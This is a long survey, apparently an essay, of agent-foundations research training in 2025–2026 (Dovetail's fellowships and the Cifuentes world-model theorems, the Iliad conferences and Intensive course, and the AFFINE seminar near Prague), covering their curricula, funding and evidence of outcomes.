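The best robot switches from right to left when k reaches 7, so the observer estimates that the door opens 7 times in 10. The robot has never stated a probability and may not represent one anywhere, but its choices contain the information. The observer can repeat the procedure for every state, action and outcome, and so recover the whole model. For a deterministic agent, one that always does the same thing in the same situation, Richens and colleagues prove that the error in each estimate P̂ is at most

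|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For the door, P is 0.7. If the robot is perfect on goals up to depth 101, the error is at most √(0.42/100), or about 0.065. If it achieves only half the best possible success rate, the maximum error rises to about 0.09. Goals a hundred times as deep would reduce either figure to about a tenth. So even an agent that often fails must encode an accurate model if it does reasonably well on very long tasks compared with the best possible agent.

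But the agent can remain ignorant of rare events. For an event that happens once in a thousand tries, the limit on the error at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that only needs to bring about the right state at the next step can behave optimally without encoding any of the probabilities.

They tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Their trained agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The recovered model was still fairly accurate on average, and it improved at about the rate in the formula with the depth of the goals the agents could handle.

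This method is attractive for safety because it doesn't require looking inside the AI, and the model would improve as the AI became more capable. The practical obstacles are large. The observer first needs a list of the possible states, and even the small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and outcome. The theorem also doesn't establish whether the agent uses the model to plan.

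The goals are also strange, since nobody trains a robot to raise its left arm and then have a door open at most seven times out of ten. Writing out the two alternatives in full means listing all 1,024 possible sequences of openings and failures. Dovetail asked fellows to find a more plausible set of goals that would still force an agent to encode its environment, possibly by assuming more about the environment's structure.

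### What one fellow proved

Santiago Cifuentes joined Dovetail in November 2025. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, February 4, 2026) extended the theorem in three ways.

Cifuentes first allowed the agent to act at random. Such an agent can meet a low enough standard without learning its environment. A robot that always picks an arm by a fair coin toss has a 50% chance of success for every k, which is at least half the best robot's chance, and its choices reveal nothing about the door. But he proved that, for such bets, an agent with a failure rate below one half must favour the better arm whenever the difference between the arms is large. The observer can then make an estimate from the point where the agent's preference changes. This estimate is less accurate than for a deterministic agent, but it still improves with the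 square root of the depth.

Next he dropped the assumption that the agent can see what state it is in. The theorem still holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals have no deadline. A blind robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door ten times, so its only real decision is which arm to raise at the start, and it needs the right probability to choose well. Cifuentes points out that such an agent could achieve its goal without ever knowing it. He expects that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, a blind agent would not need to know the underlying world.

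This illustrates why agent foundations is hard to do well. The proof is valid, but most people would not call a robot a general agent if it wanders blindly until it succeeds. The result is most useful for showing which part of the definition to change, and Cifuentes lists the version with observed goals as future work.

The third extension comes closest to what Dovetail had asked for. It needs goals with only two sequences instead of a huge number. The observer asks a deterministic robot to choose between having the door open r times in a row and having it stay shut s times in a row. If the door opens 70% of the time, the first has probability 0.7ʳ and the second 0.3ˢ. If s is 10, the best robot chooses the openings up to r = 33 and the door staying shut from r = 34. Only a probability between about 0.697 and 0.701 fits both choices. The method's error shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n,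 apart from a logarithmic factor, which is much faster than the original limit of 1/√n.

Cifuentes also emphasises that there are far fewer goals of this kind, so the agent doesn't have to be as general. That advantage is smaller than it sounds, because Richens and colleagues had already noted that their proof uses only about n of the goals their theorem mentions. The new goals are easier to describe, but they can require the agent to choose well between two outcomes that will almost certainly not happen. In the robot example, each alternative succeeds less than once in 100,000 attempts, whereas in the original bets the better arm always wins at least half the time. It is debatable which set of goals is more plausible for a real agent.

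Even so, Cifuentes finished a paper with new theorems in about three months, roughly the time Altair had thought too short for useful results. He worked under the same leaders as other fellows, and in the same field. The main difference may have been his problem, for which Richens and colleagues had already settled the definitions and published a proof. Cifuentes says his first extension uses the same strategy as their proof. He could therefore skip most of the "pre-mathematical" stage that takes up so much of a newcomer's time. He may also have been unusually well prepared, and one paper isn't enough to separate the two explanations.

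### The rest of the group, and its position in 2026

The second cohort had at least seven members, slightly more than Dovetail had planned. Most worked on explanations or early results. *Upcoming Dovetail fellow talks & discussion* (2026) announced their closing talks, which began on January 31. Léo Cymbalista, a physics undergraduate, introduced computational mechanics, which he hoped would help determine when one random process is modelling another. Guillermo Martin surveyed theorems on when a single reward signal can represent an agent's goals. Winter Cross studied agents simple enough to describe as finite-state machines, and argued that those that behave robustly must share a feature of their internal structure.

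Margot Stakenborg, who had a background in physics and its philosophy, argued against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which predicts that different learning systems will form similar concepts. In her view, physics is a patchwork of theories for different scales, and current AI systems may resemble each other because they learn from similar human data. If she is right, a world model extracted from an AI may be harder to interpret than the door example suggests.

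As in the first cohort, the fellows had separate projects, but several concerned the same question of what an agent's behaviour reveals about its structure. The leaders have also continued to write explainers. Altair lists posts that work through the Touchette-Lloyd theorem, and Harwood, who found Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation hard to read in the original, has written an introduction to it.

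Dovetail (2026) advertised another ten-week fellowship for that summer, offering full-time fellows £12,000, over 70% more than the year before. The Oxford Mathematical Institute (2026) passed the advertisement on to its mathematicians in April, noting that they needed no experience in AI safety. Dovetail now offered one-page descriptions of its example problems and named world models as a running theme. It also said that "many" of its ideas still needed a mathematical form, compared with "almost all" a year earlier. These changes should help newcomers start sooner, though the six-week estimate stayed the same.

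The funding had become more restrictive. Fellows had to live in the UK and finish by mid-August, and Dovetail could no longer suggest that some would stay for a year. The deadline suggests that the ARIA money for fellows ended around then, although ARIA still lists the project as active. Dovetail does not appear to have published results from the summer cohort by early October 2026, but the fellowship was due to end only a few weeks earlier, so the lack of results is weak evidence of how the work went. It is unclear whether the group has money for another round, and the LTFF, which paid for the first one, has closed.

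## Iliad: from a conference to courses and fellowships, 2024 to 2026

Iliad, which began with a conference in 2024, trains far more people than Dovetail. According to Iliad, about 68 people took its course, the Iliad Intensive, between April and August 2026. It wants to start a new group every month in both London and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2027, if it can find the money and the applicants. But the course covers alignment theory in general, and agent foundations is only a small part of it.

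### Three conferences at Lighthaven

All three conferences took place at Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley. Iliad (2024) announced the first, called ILIAD, for August 28 to September 3, 2024. Tickets were free, and attendees could ask for help with travel or housing. About 120 people came, and the organisers turned others away because there were too few places.

ILIAD was an "unconference", where participants propose and lead their own sessions. The organisers knew some people would find this daunting, so they also arranged five tracks. Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus led the one on singular learning theory, and Tom Everitt led one on using causal models to understand what agents have an incentive to do. Paul Riechers covered computational mechanics, which studies the information a system must keep to predict a process. Daniel Herrmann, evidently the same one who had organised MIRI's local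 group in Irvine, led the agent-foundations track. John Wentworth's track was about how these subjects fit together.

The second conference, ODYSSEY, ran from August 25 to 29, 2025, and again had over 100 participants. The third, AENEID, was scheduled for August 3 to 7, 2026, and Iliad planned for 150 to 200 people. The format and most of the subjects stayed the same, though the later announcements added debate between AI systems and other ways for people to supervise AIs more capable than themselves. These conferences were separate from Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel's agent-foundations meetings at Carnegie Mellon.

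The conferences partly replaced MIRI's summer program as a place for newcomers to meet established theorists. The 2024 speakers included Wentworth, Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant. Some guests came from outside alignment organisations, including Simon DeDeo of Carnegie Mellon and the Santa Fe Institute, who was on the 2025 list according to the copy of the conference's homepage in Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance*.

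Open Philanthropy paid for at least part of ODYSSEY through Epistea, a Czech nonprofit that also handles money for Jan Kulveit's research group in Prague. Good Ventures, a foundation that works with Open Philanthropy, lists $200,000 for the conference. Longterm Wiki's *Epistea — AI Safety Conference* gives a later total of $326,630 in two grants, or at most about $3,300 per participant.

### Somewhere to publish

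Iliad also used the conferences to start a journal. Iliad (2025) argued that academic publishing still had no good venue for abstract, long-term alignment research. Academics complained that alignment researchers were sloppy and ignored earlier literature, while alignment researchers found academia slow and too concerned with credentials. The organisers thought both complaints were largely true. They pointed out that game theory and cybernetics had benefited from a founding conference followed by a journal.

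The first issue of the *Proceedings of ILIAD* contained nine workshop papers and took more than eight months to appear. The organisers randomly assigned each author two other submissions to review, so people often reviewed papers outside their expertise. The organisers found it hard to keep a consistent standard, and the work was a burden because it was nobody's main priority. But they received enough submissions, which had been their main worry, and thought the overall quality was good.

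For the second issue, they planned to finish reviews within two months and pay about $200 for a useful review, or $400 for an exceptional one. A reviewer would earn another $100 for writing a second abstract to help readers decide whether to read the paper. With about 25 submissions and two useful reviews of each, the reviews would cost around $10,000, much less than the grants for ODYSSEY.

The editors avoid subjects that other journals already review well, which excludes almost all interpretability. They don't require novelty if at least a few researchers would find a paper much more useful than what already exists. When a reader asked about a paper comparing definitions of "agent" across fields, the editors said they would love to see one. Their openness to such papers could help beginners like Dovetail's first fellows, because the *Proceedings* is one of the few venues that might publish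 an explanation of existing research.

### From meetings to a residency

An early draft of The Iliad Project's website lists only conferences and other events among the organisation's activities. Iliad ran its first training program, a six-week residency in London, with PIBBSS (now called Principles of Intelligence) from January 5 to February 13, 2026.

PIBBSS's *Research Residency 2026* (2025) was mainly for people with a doctorate, or close to one, in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. It paid $6,000 to $15,000, depending on seniority. Each resident worked with a mentor to write a research proposal, and Iliad would then help them apply to outside funders for another 6 to 24 months of support. Refine, which Iliad's director Gietelink Oldenziel had attended, had a similar aim, but its participants had one generalist mentor, and most had less research experience.

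The organisers offered 35 project topics and marked 20 as more developed, some with existing teams residents could join. By a rough count, 12 of the 35 topics belonged to agent foundations, including embedded agency, rational preferences and how an agent can trust its successor. Only two of those 12 were among the more developed topics, compared with 18 of the other 23. So a resident who chose agent foundations would usually have had to work out the project themselves, even in a program with mentors.

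In early 2026 Iliad replaced the residency with two programs, the Intensive for teaching and the Iliad Fellowship for research. People who did very well in the Intensive could go on to the fellowship, which lasted three months to give fellows time to produce substantial research. The conferences probably made it easier to start the Intensive quickly. Singular learning theory, computational mechanics and agent foundations each had a conference track in 2024 and a day in the 2026 curriculum, and Iliad already knew people who could write about them.

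### What the Intensive teaches

The Intensive normally runs for four weeks, five days a week, from 10am to 6pm. Iliad estimates about 6.5 hours of learning a day, or 130 hours in total. It compares the course to ARENA, which teaches the engineering side of alignment research, but says the Intensive has more mathematics and less coding. The days mix lectures, reading, discussion, coding and mathematical exercises. On the reinforcement learning day, participants can program simple learning algorithms or prove that the algorithms converge.

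In May 2026, Lang, Udell and Gietelink Oldenziel released the April curriculum in *The Iliad Intensive Course Materials* (2026), with lecture notes, exercises and solutions. About 20 people had contributed. Iliad (2026) divides the curriculum into 19 modules, each meant for one day.

| Cluster | Days | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | 3 | The problem itself; what AI companies do about it; learning what people want from their behaviour |
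| Learning | 5 | Limits on any learner; puzzles of deep learning; singular learning theory; training dynamics; tracing behaviour back to training data |
| Abstractions and interpretability | 4 | Machine-learning engineering; the insides of neural networks; computational mechanics; natural abstractions |
| Agency | 4 | Reinforcement learning; idealised agents; agent foundations; world models |
| Safety guarantees | 3 | Debate; hidden messages and backdoors; proofs about what a network does |

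One day of the course, or about 5%, is dedicated to agent foundations. The days on idealised agents, world models and natural abstractions also cover what agents and their concepts are, so a generous count is four days, or 21%. Five days cover learning, about three cover interpretability, and the day on debate is the main one on oversight.

Even the material on oversight is theoretical, as the debate module shows. Suppose an AI claims to have a million-step proof, too long for anyone to read. It states what the proof has established by the halfway point, and a second AI says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half, and after about 20 rounds a person has to check only one step. Participants prove results about how much a judge could verify in this way under ideal conditions. They also study why real debates may fail, such as when an argument is wrong but the AI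 attacking it can't find the error.

### A day on idealised agents

The module on idealised agents has two parts. In the first, participants work through exercises on AIXI, a mathematical ideal of a learning agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its environment. At each step the agent takes an action a and receives an observation and a reward, which together make up its percept e. The percept may depend on everything that has happened so far, the history h. The agent predicts it by averaging over its hypotheses ν:

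ξ(e | h, a) = Σ w(ν | h) · ν(e | h, a),

where w(ν | h) is the probability the agent gives to ν after seeing h. Simpler hypotheses start with higher probabilities. AIXI then chooses the actions with the highest expected future reward according to ξ.

One of the main results is that these predictions converge to the truth "on-policy", meaning for the actions the agent actually takes. To see why this qualification matters, suppose an agent knows that a lever pays out either 80% or 20% of the time, and at first considers the two equally likely. The agent's beliefs change quickly if the lever keeps paying.

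| Payouts in a row | Probability that the lever is the 80% kind | Predicted chance of the next payout |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 80% | 68% |
| 2 | 94% | 76% |
| 3 | 98% | 79% |

Suppose the agent also has a button that gives a reward 60% of the time. If it cares only about the next reward, it will press the button forever, because it predicts only a 50% chance of a reward from the lever. Its predictions about the button are right, so it has converged on-policy, but it never learns that the lever might be better. An agent that plans ahead will try the lever if it has at least four plays left, because the information is then worth the initial risk.

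Participants also prove that AIXI eventually performs well in any environment where learning is possible. This excludes environments where one mistake can do permanent damage, such as a bad pull that breaks the machine for good, and the real world contains many mistakes of that kind. AIXI also needs the true environment to be among its hypotheses, an assumption that Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism tries to avoid. No computer could run AIXI, and an earlier module covers the reasons to think that no efficient learner can handle every possible environment.

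In the second part, participants study when an agent's preferences can be written as a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. They learn which assumptions are necessary and what happens if an agent violates one. This is useful preparation for an argument elsewhere in the materials about an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone can lead such an agent through a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The argument's conclusion, which one reader disputed, is that any agent that reliably avoids such losses must behave as if it had a utility function.

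The usual counterexample is an agent that cannot compare some of its options. Imagine someone who has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Tokyo, and would still have none if the Tokyo job paid $1,000 more. No utility function can describe this person if having no preference means assigning equal numbers, because both Tokyo jobs would then have the same number as the Paris job, yet the person prefers the better-paid one. They could lose $1,000 by swapping the better-paid Tokyo job for the Paris job, then the Paris job for the other Tokyo job. But they can prevent this by never accepting an option worse than one they have already given up.

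A defender could reply that in any one series of offers, this person still acts like someone with a utility function. The disagreement is then partly about what "behave as if" means. The reader thought the controversy had mostly been settled in favour of the objection, and mentioned that Kosoy had called the simple version of the argument a weak man, meaning a poor representative of its side. The dispute illustrates how hard it is to write a textbook for agent foundations, since researchers disagree about one of the first arguments a student meets.

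The agent-foundations day also covers Löb's theorem and the difficulty it creates for self-modifying agents, agents that trust their successors, logical uncertainty, two newer decision theories, and the thermodynamics of optimization. The day has 6.5 hours for six topics, or little more than an hour each. Even on the generous count of four days, the Intensive provides about 26 hours on agent foundations, far less than Dovetail's six weeks.

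The first version of the course was also very rushed, and the education director admits that the authors wrote almost every module in the two days before teaching it. Participants in April mostly liked the course and recommended it, and one called it "life changing", but their feedback also showed that the teaching was uneven and that some doubted the choice of topics. Iliad has since been hiring teachers and writers, and wants notes good enough for participants to learn from even when the teaching is poor. This is a sensible aim, and the published notes also help people who never attend.

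### Admission, allowances and funders

When it announced the later 2026 programs, Iliad said it would select people by "estimated mathematical strength". Earlier it had also mentioned research experience, general competence and motivation. It doesn't require a doctorate, even for the more selective fellowship. The course was not very hard to get into at first. Iliad accepted 16 of 40 applicants in April, and told someone who had taken three undergraduate courses and taught themselves linear algebra and real analysis that they would probably have got in.

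The number of applicants rose tenfold between April and September, which implies about 400 for the September course. The education director thinks this was mostly due to novelty and outreach. People can also apply to any number of Iliad's programs with one form that takes about ten minutes, so some of the 400 may have been only mildly interested. Still, Iliad could be much more selective than before. Choosing people for their mathematical ability makes sense for a course full of proofs, but that ability is a weaker guide to who can find the right definitions when nobody has written them down yet.

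Participants in the Intensive receive $5,000 for travel and housing, plus office space and weekday lunches and dinners. The first three groups had about 16, 15 and 37 members, so their allowances came to about $340,000. If Iliad ran 24 courses in 2027, each as large as the one in August, it would teach almost 900 people and pay them $4.4 million. Fellows in autumn 2026 were to get $6,000 a month, or about $18,000 in total. Iliad calls this an allowance for travel and housing, but Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* lists it as a salary.

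It is unclear who pays for the courses. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists no grant to Iliad. It includes $1,014,000 for PIBBSS, Iliad's partner in the first fellowship, but $994,000 of that depended on PIBBSS raising money from other donors. Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI — General Support (2025)* (2025) records about $1.65 million for the research centre where Iliad holds its London programs. Neither grant shows how much money Iliad has. In mid-2026 Iliad was recruiting for several roles, including a grant writer.

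### The fellowships and the case for hurrying

The first Iliad Fellowship ran from June to August 2026 in London, with Principles of Intelligence. Its organisers didn't decide what fellows should produce until later in the program. This is a bigger problem than writing lectures the night before, because fellows who know from the start that they must write a paper or funding proposal can choose a smaller question.

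The autumn fellowship began on September 7 and was due to end on December 4. Iliad (2026) then added three more fellowships, starting in October, November and December and lasting 11 to 14 weeks each. If they all run as scheduled, four groups of fellows will overlap in the first days of December. Iliad also began using fellows to teach the Intensive because it was short of teachers. Some fellows will learn the material better by teaching it, but teaching takes time from their research.

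Iliad said it added the extra groups because "timelines are short". It expects very powerful AI soon and wants people to enter the field as early as possible. It also said it had enough good applicants. Starting earlier does matter more if timelines are short. If researchers have two years left in which their work can make a difference, someone who starts four months earlier gains a sixth of that time.

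But the same belief weakens the case for training theorists at all, as Adam Shimi's reasons for closing Refine suggest. With only two years left, a newcomer who spends several months on background and several more on a first result has used much of that time. Iliad may be able to shorten the process. It has been hiring engineers to automate parts of its research, and graduates of the Intensive can join groups such as Timaeus that already have well-defined problems. Joining such a group seems a more promising route in learning theory than in agent foundations, where fewer of them exist.

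Growing this fast could also make the training worse. Each new group needs mentors who can tell a good problem from a bad one, and Alex Altair had struggled to follow just four projects. The director of education describes Iliad as "a chaotic place" whose management can barely keep up with its growth. Waiting a few months could have let the organisers learn from the first fellowship before they started the next four. They had apparently published no research from the summer group by early October 2026, when the autumn fellows still had two months left.

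## AFFINE: a month of peer teaching in 2026

AFFINE, a new program, brought thirty people to a chateau in Hostačov, near Prague, from April 28 to May 28, 2026. They came to study how to align a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people. The program told them they didn't need to produce anything. The organisers believed that most programs push newcomers towards problems that yield results within a few months, and away from basic questions that nobody yet knows how to state.

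Mateusz Bagiński, who created AFFINE, had studied cognitive science and worked on alignment theory with Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, formerly of MIRI. Sofie Meyer, a cognitive neuroscientist by training, looked after participants' wellbeing. Attila Ujvari and an organiser known as plex helped design the event. Ujvari runs CEEALAR, a residence for AI safety researchers in Blackpool. The 19 mentors included several teachers from older programs, among them Abram Demski, Vanessa Kosoy, Jan Kulveit and Linda Linsefors.

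### The plan and the money

AFFINE's *One Month to Study, Explain, and Try to Solve Superintelligence Alignment* (2026) proposed a seminar for about 35 people in four one-week phases. Participants would spend the first week rotating through small groups and starting on basic material. They would then work in stable "pods" of three to five people for two weeks, and use the last week for presentations and planning what to do next.

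Linsefors had endorsed the project after a call with plex, but she became less enthusiastic when she read about the pods, which plex had not described to her. In his reply, plex mostly agreed. People who want to produce new research together need time to understand each other's thinking, but people learning existing ideas benefit from changing partners, because each new partner may know something they don't. The organisers later described one-to-one sessions and loose groups around whiteboards, so the pods had probably disappeared or become unimportant.

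The budget for the month was $179,520, or about $6,000 for each of the thirty participants. The course, food and lodging were free for participants, and the organisers were seeking separate funding for stipends. They also wanted to choose about ten participants for another eleven months of study and research. To help donors decide, they estimated how much of the project's full value they could achieve at different funding levels.

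| Total raised | What it would pay for | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | Bagiński's preparation while larger funders decided | 6% |
| $180,000 | The seminar | 44% |
| $240,000 | The seminar and a minimal fellowship | 70% |
| $1,616,000 | The seminar and the full fellowship | 100% |

On these figures, the $60,000 for a minimal fellowship would add 26 percentage points of value, while the next $1.4 million would add only 30. The minimal version meant rooms at CEEALAR and very small stipends for three to seven people, or roughly $800 to $1,800 per person per month. The full version would have cost about $13,000 per fellow per month. But plex conceded that the estimate overstated the value of the minimal version, which would probably have missed many of the best applicants.

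By mid-February a private funder had agreed to cover the seminar, which the organisers had moved from March to late April. The fellowship still had no funding. AFFINE does not appear to have published the seminar's actual cost.

AFFINE's call for applications, *Superintelligence Alignment Seminar (1 month focused upskilling)*, was aimed particularly at people who had not yet studied alignment in depth. The organisers considered fast learning and a desire to find the truth far more important than technical knowledge, though most accepted applicants had a substantial background in science or mathematics. One rejected applicant, who had some experience of data science and had read a lot about AI safety, complained that they had expected a course that started from zero.

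The residential format also excluded some people. Commenting on the copy of the call on AFFINE's site, a parent of three young children offered to move the family near Prague for the month, but could not live at the venue. The organisers extended the deadline by two weeks and eventually received so many applications that they added an online version. It offered streamed talks and online discussions, but no mentored projects. It had no fixed time commitment, but the organisers expected people to spend about 5–10 hours a week on it.

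### How participants taught each other

AFFINE had mentors but did not want participants to depend on them. The organisers thought that good mentors were too scarce, and that working under one discourages newcomers from taking charge of their own research. Most of the teaching therefore came from other participants:

1. The organisers listed topics that they thought might matter for aligning a superintelligence, and collected reading material in a custom app.
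2. A participant chose a topic, read about it and discussed it with others until they understood why it mattered.
3. The participant marked themselves in the app as able and willing to explain it.
4. Anyone who wanted to learn the topic could find them there and arrange a session.
5. The person who had just learned it could then offer to teach it too.

AFFINE's description of a typical day combines several people's experiences. A participant hears Demski give a remote talk on the different forms of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once someone optimises for it. The participant then finds someone on the app to explain geometric rationality, a theory of choice that averages by multiplying instead of adding, and they arrange a session for the next day. The participant also gets individual advice from a mentor on how to do research, and later joins an argument at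 a whiteboard.

This system can spread an idea quickly. Suppose one person in a group of thirty understands a topic. Explaining it to the others one at a time would take that person 29 sessions. If everyone who has learned the topic teaches one new person in each round, the number who know it doubles each round, and the whole group knows it after five. But mistakes can spread in the same way. If each explanation has a 10% chance of losing an important point, someone five explanations away from the original teacher has a 59% chance of hearing that point.

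Such mistakes are especially hard to catch in alignment theory, which has no textbook with answers to check against. The mentors' talks and advice could correct some of them. People also notice what they haven't understood when they teach, which is why Alex Altair had encouraged Dovetail's fellows to write explanations.

The organisers had promised free weekends and about eight hours of work a day from Monday to Friday. According to AFFINE, the seminar had planned talks and workshops on four days a week, and sessions proposed by participants on two more. The organisers later concluded they had scheduled too much. They now think the most valuable activity was thinking at a whiteboard, and want to leave more time for it.

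### Why the organisers told people to stop

The organisers had told participants that nobody would judge them by their output or how many concepts they learned. Participants did not believe this and tried to work out what the organisers secretly wanted. Halfway through the month, the organisers called a compulsory meeting and told participants to stop, because the participants were putting far too much effort into work they could show others and too little into alignment itself. One attendee was very impressed and had never heard of another event doing this.

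The organisers then said they wanted ambitious theoretical work, and asked people to avoid experiments and anything they could make significant progress on within a month.

Participants had good reason to think they were being judged. According to the call, the organisers would select people for the year-long fellowship partly by how well they collaborated, and under the proposal Bagiński would continuously assess how the month was going for each participant. Benson-Tilsen had also warned that the planned presentations could create pressure to "publish or perish". He suggested giving full credit for presenting a basic question and explaining why the obvious answers were unsatisfactory, even without results. In reply, plex said that people would present existing ideas they had learned, not necessarily new research. They could still compete over how much they had learned.

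The organisers believe they eventually got people to think freely, though they admit they can't measure it. As evidence, they mention how many whiteboards participants filled instead of reading or writing papers. This is weak evidence, because participants could also fill whiteboards to have something to show other people. They may have learned what kind of output the organisers preferred.

### What participants reported

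A month after the seminar, participants rated how strongly they would recommend it at an average of 9.1 out of 10. They rated its effect on their model of the alignment problem at 8.6, on their long-term productivity at 8, and on their mental state at 8.1. On average, they were still in contact with 7.3 people from the seminar and would consider asking more than ten people from it for a small favour, such as reviewing a post.

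All these figures are self-reported, and AFFINE gives neither a comparison group nor the number of people who answered. The 8.6 means that participants thought the seminar had changed their view of alignment a great deal, but their new view may not be more accurate. One month is also too early to know much about long-term productivity. The number of contacts is more informative because it concerns what people did, although thirty people who lived together for a month would probably have made friends whatever they were studying. The organisers described their numbers as really good but also wrote that the numbers don't matter.

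Some participants wanted to work in governance or public communication. The organisers at first saw this as a flaw in a theory seminar, even though their proposal had listed explaining alignment to governments as one of its three goals. These participants later told the organisers that the seminar was much more useful than governance events. That is plausible, since someone who understands how unsettled the field is should be harder to persuade that a minor technical advance has solved alignment. The organisers now intend to invite such people on purpose.

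### Mayer's objection

Johannes Mayer, who had tried to teach alignment research himself, thought AFFINE's organisers had no model of how to make people good at it. In a comment on their proposal, he took the phrase "deep technical engagement" to mean studying existing literature. He doubted this would work reliably, because researchers don't yet have a good model of the alignment problem and have to notice what confuses them, examine it from different angles, and keep going when there is no obvious next step.

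Mayer had found it difficult to get students even to try this. Some were distracted by problems that were interesting and tractable but unimportant. Others studied mathematics or read all of Kosoy's work. He had nothing against either, but thought people used them as an escape, because learning linear algebra may be hard but the path is clear. John Wentworth was the only person Mayer knew who had seriously tried to teach the necessary skills on a larger scale, and even he seemed to have taught only a fraction of them. Mayer still expected the seminar to be worth holding.

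Bagiński answered that the organisers knew about these difficulties and would put a lot of effort into teaching research skills, though he did not expect most people to acquire them. The seminar and the first two months of the fellowship would concentrate on understanding the problem. This would help people who wanted to do original research by showing them which lines of thought predictably fail and why. The most promising participants could develop the other skills over the rest of the year. Even people who never became researchers might improve public discussion and policy.

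This is a good defence of a year-long program, but only the first month took place, so Mayer's objection still applies to much of what AFFINE has done. The meeting halfway through also suggests that he had predicted participants' behaviour fairly well, since they had a month free to think about the hardest questions but had drifted towards work with visible results. Mayer joined the seminar as a mentor, and the organisers have since moved closer to his view. They plan workshops on research skills, including the exercise in which one person builds a proposal and another tries to break it, and they want to study Wentworth's program at MATS.

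They also plan to introduce the hard problems earlier and give each participant a regular mentor. So they want more direction for beginners, as Wentworth and Adam Shimi did after their own programs, but they also want fewer scheduled hours.

Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher who later became a mentor, worried about the proposal's tone and selection criteria. He thought people who set out to solve an extremely difficult problem tend to have trouble finding promising directions, and he would rather participants left with a sense of why alignment is interesting. He also feared that choosing "decent team players" would exclude some of the best scientists, and that choosing people who wanted to save the world would favour a motivation that makes open-ended theory harder. In reply, plex said that curiosity and "weird" geniuses were welcome, but he wanted nearly everyone to take the danger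 seriously so that the group would share an ambition. The midway meeting gives Ngo's view some support, because people who feel responsible for preventing a catastrophe may find it particularly hard to spend a month without visible results.

### Why learn to frame problems when AI can do mathematics

AFFINE's organisers also defend their approach with a forecast about AI. Their argument has four steps:

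1. AI systems improve fastest at problems that someone has stated precisely and whose answers are easy to check, such as coding and technical mathematics.
2. By default, people will hand much of the work of aligning superintelligence to weaker AI systems.
3. Even if those systems are trustworthy, they will be worse at finding the right questions than at answering them, and people will struggle to evaluate intellectual work that they can't do themselves.
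4. Progress will therefore depend on people who understand the problem well enough to find the right questions and state them clearly.

AFFINE's evidence from 2026 supports the first step. Demski said that with Anthropic's Claude 4.8 he felt able to keep making progress in a way that was new to him. The organisers found that Fable, another Claude model, was much better than Claude 4.8 at mathematical research. These are users' impressions, but they come from people who do this kind of work. They don't show how quickly the models are improving at framing problems, but a model could improve more slowly at framing than at mathematics and still overtake most newcomers at both.

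Santiago Cifuentes's February 2026 world-model paper from Dovetail is a useful test of how separate the two skills are. An AI that is good at mathematics might soon do much of the proving in such a paper. A person would still have to notice that the blindly wandering agent in his proof is not what most people mean by a general agent. This supports AFFINE, but Cifuentes found the weakness in the definition by working out what followed from it. If AI makes proofs quicker to produce, theorists can test many more definitions and discard the bad ones sooner. A newcomer may therefore learn more about framing by doing mathematics with an AI than by avoiding technical work for a month.

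Conceptual work is hard to judge, whether it comes from an AI or an AFFINE participant. The organisers could count talks and teaching sessions, but they have no test for how well a participant frames a problem, which is the skill they most want to teach.

The argument also depends on how long the training takes. Benson-Tilsen, who recommended the project to donors, thinks learning to approach the core problem probably takes several years. Someone who began at Hostačov might be ready in 2029, and their training would matter most if AI were still bad at finding the right questions by then. That is far from certain, given how much the organisers thought the models had improved from one version to the next. The argument is strong enough to justify a small program that teaches a neglected skill, but it doesn't show that most newcomers should choose it over technical training.

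### Plans for a second seminar

After the seminar, AFFINE asked donors for two months' pay at minimum wage for Bagiński, Julia Persson and Noa Hölzer, who had been a full-time mentor at Hostačov under the name Ouro. They would use the time to recruit mentors, talk to academics, follow up with participants and try out new workshops. They had scheduled a second seminar for January 2027 and wanted to start a longer fellowship. The organisers of PIBBSS were interested in working with them.

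AFFINE's account on Manifund shows one donation, $10,000 for event preparation, from around July 2026. If all of it went on the three salaries, each person received about $1,700 a month. The donation would not pay for another seminar, let alone a fellowship, and AFFINE does not appear to have announced funding for either. It could have other funding, since the account doesn't list the private funder's payment for the first seminar.

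In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended two grants totalling $244,000 to an "Agent Foundations Field Network" that also uses the name AFFINE. The grants were for technical research and algorithm design. It is unclear whether this network is the same organisation as the one behind the seminar, whose organisers said in early 2026 that their project had just started and had raised no money.

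The lack of a fellowship matters because the original proposal relied on it for most of the research training. Benson-Tilsen had advised donors to give at least $240,000, enough for the seminar and the minimal fellowship, because he thought much of what people learned in a month might otherwise be wasted.

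## What the outcome figures can show

Besides ratings like AFFINE's 9.1 out of 10, small programs publish counts of posts, papers, jobs, grants and new research agendas. AI Safety Camp also has an estimate of its spending per new researcher. It is much harder to find out what would have happened without the programs. Laura Thomas-Walters (2026), an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 talent programs for *Do AI safety talent programmes work*. She found that none had published results for a comparison group, such as rejected applicants, and none had fixed its outcome measures before a cohort began. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. The 17 include AI Safety Camp, PIBBSS and MATS, but not Refine, Dovetail, Iliad or AFFINE.

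### What each measure misses

Participants' ratings are easy to collect, but people can enjoy a course without learning much. An article on NextBillion, a website about business and development, describes a training service for farmers that used both a satisfaction survey and a randomised trial. More farmers recommended the service than criticised it, but the trial showed that it had not increased their knowledge of good farming practices. The evaluators could test that knowledge, but nobody has a comparable test for how well someone understands the alignment problem.

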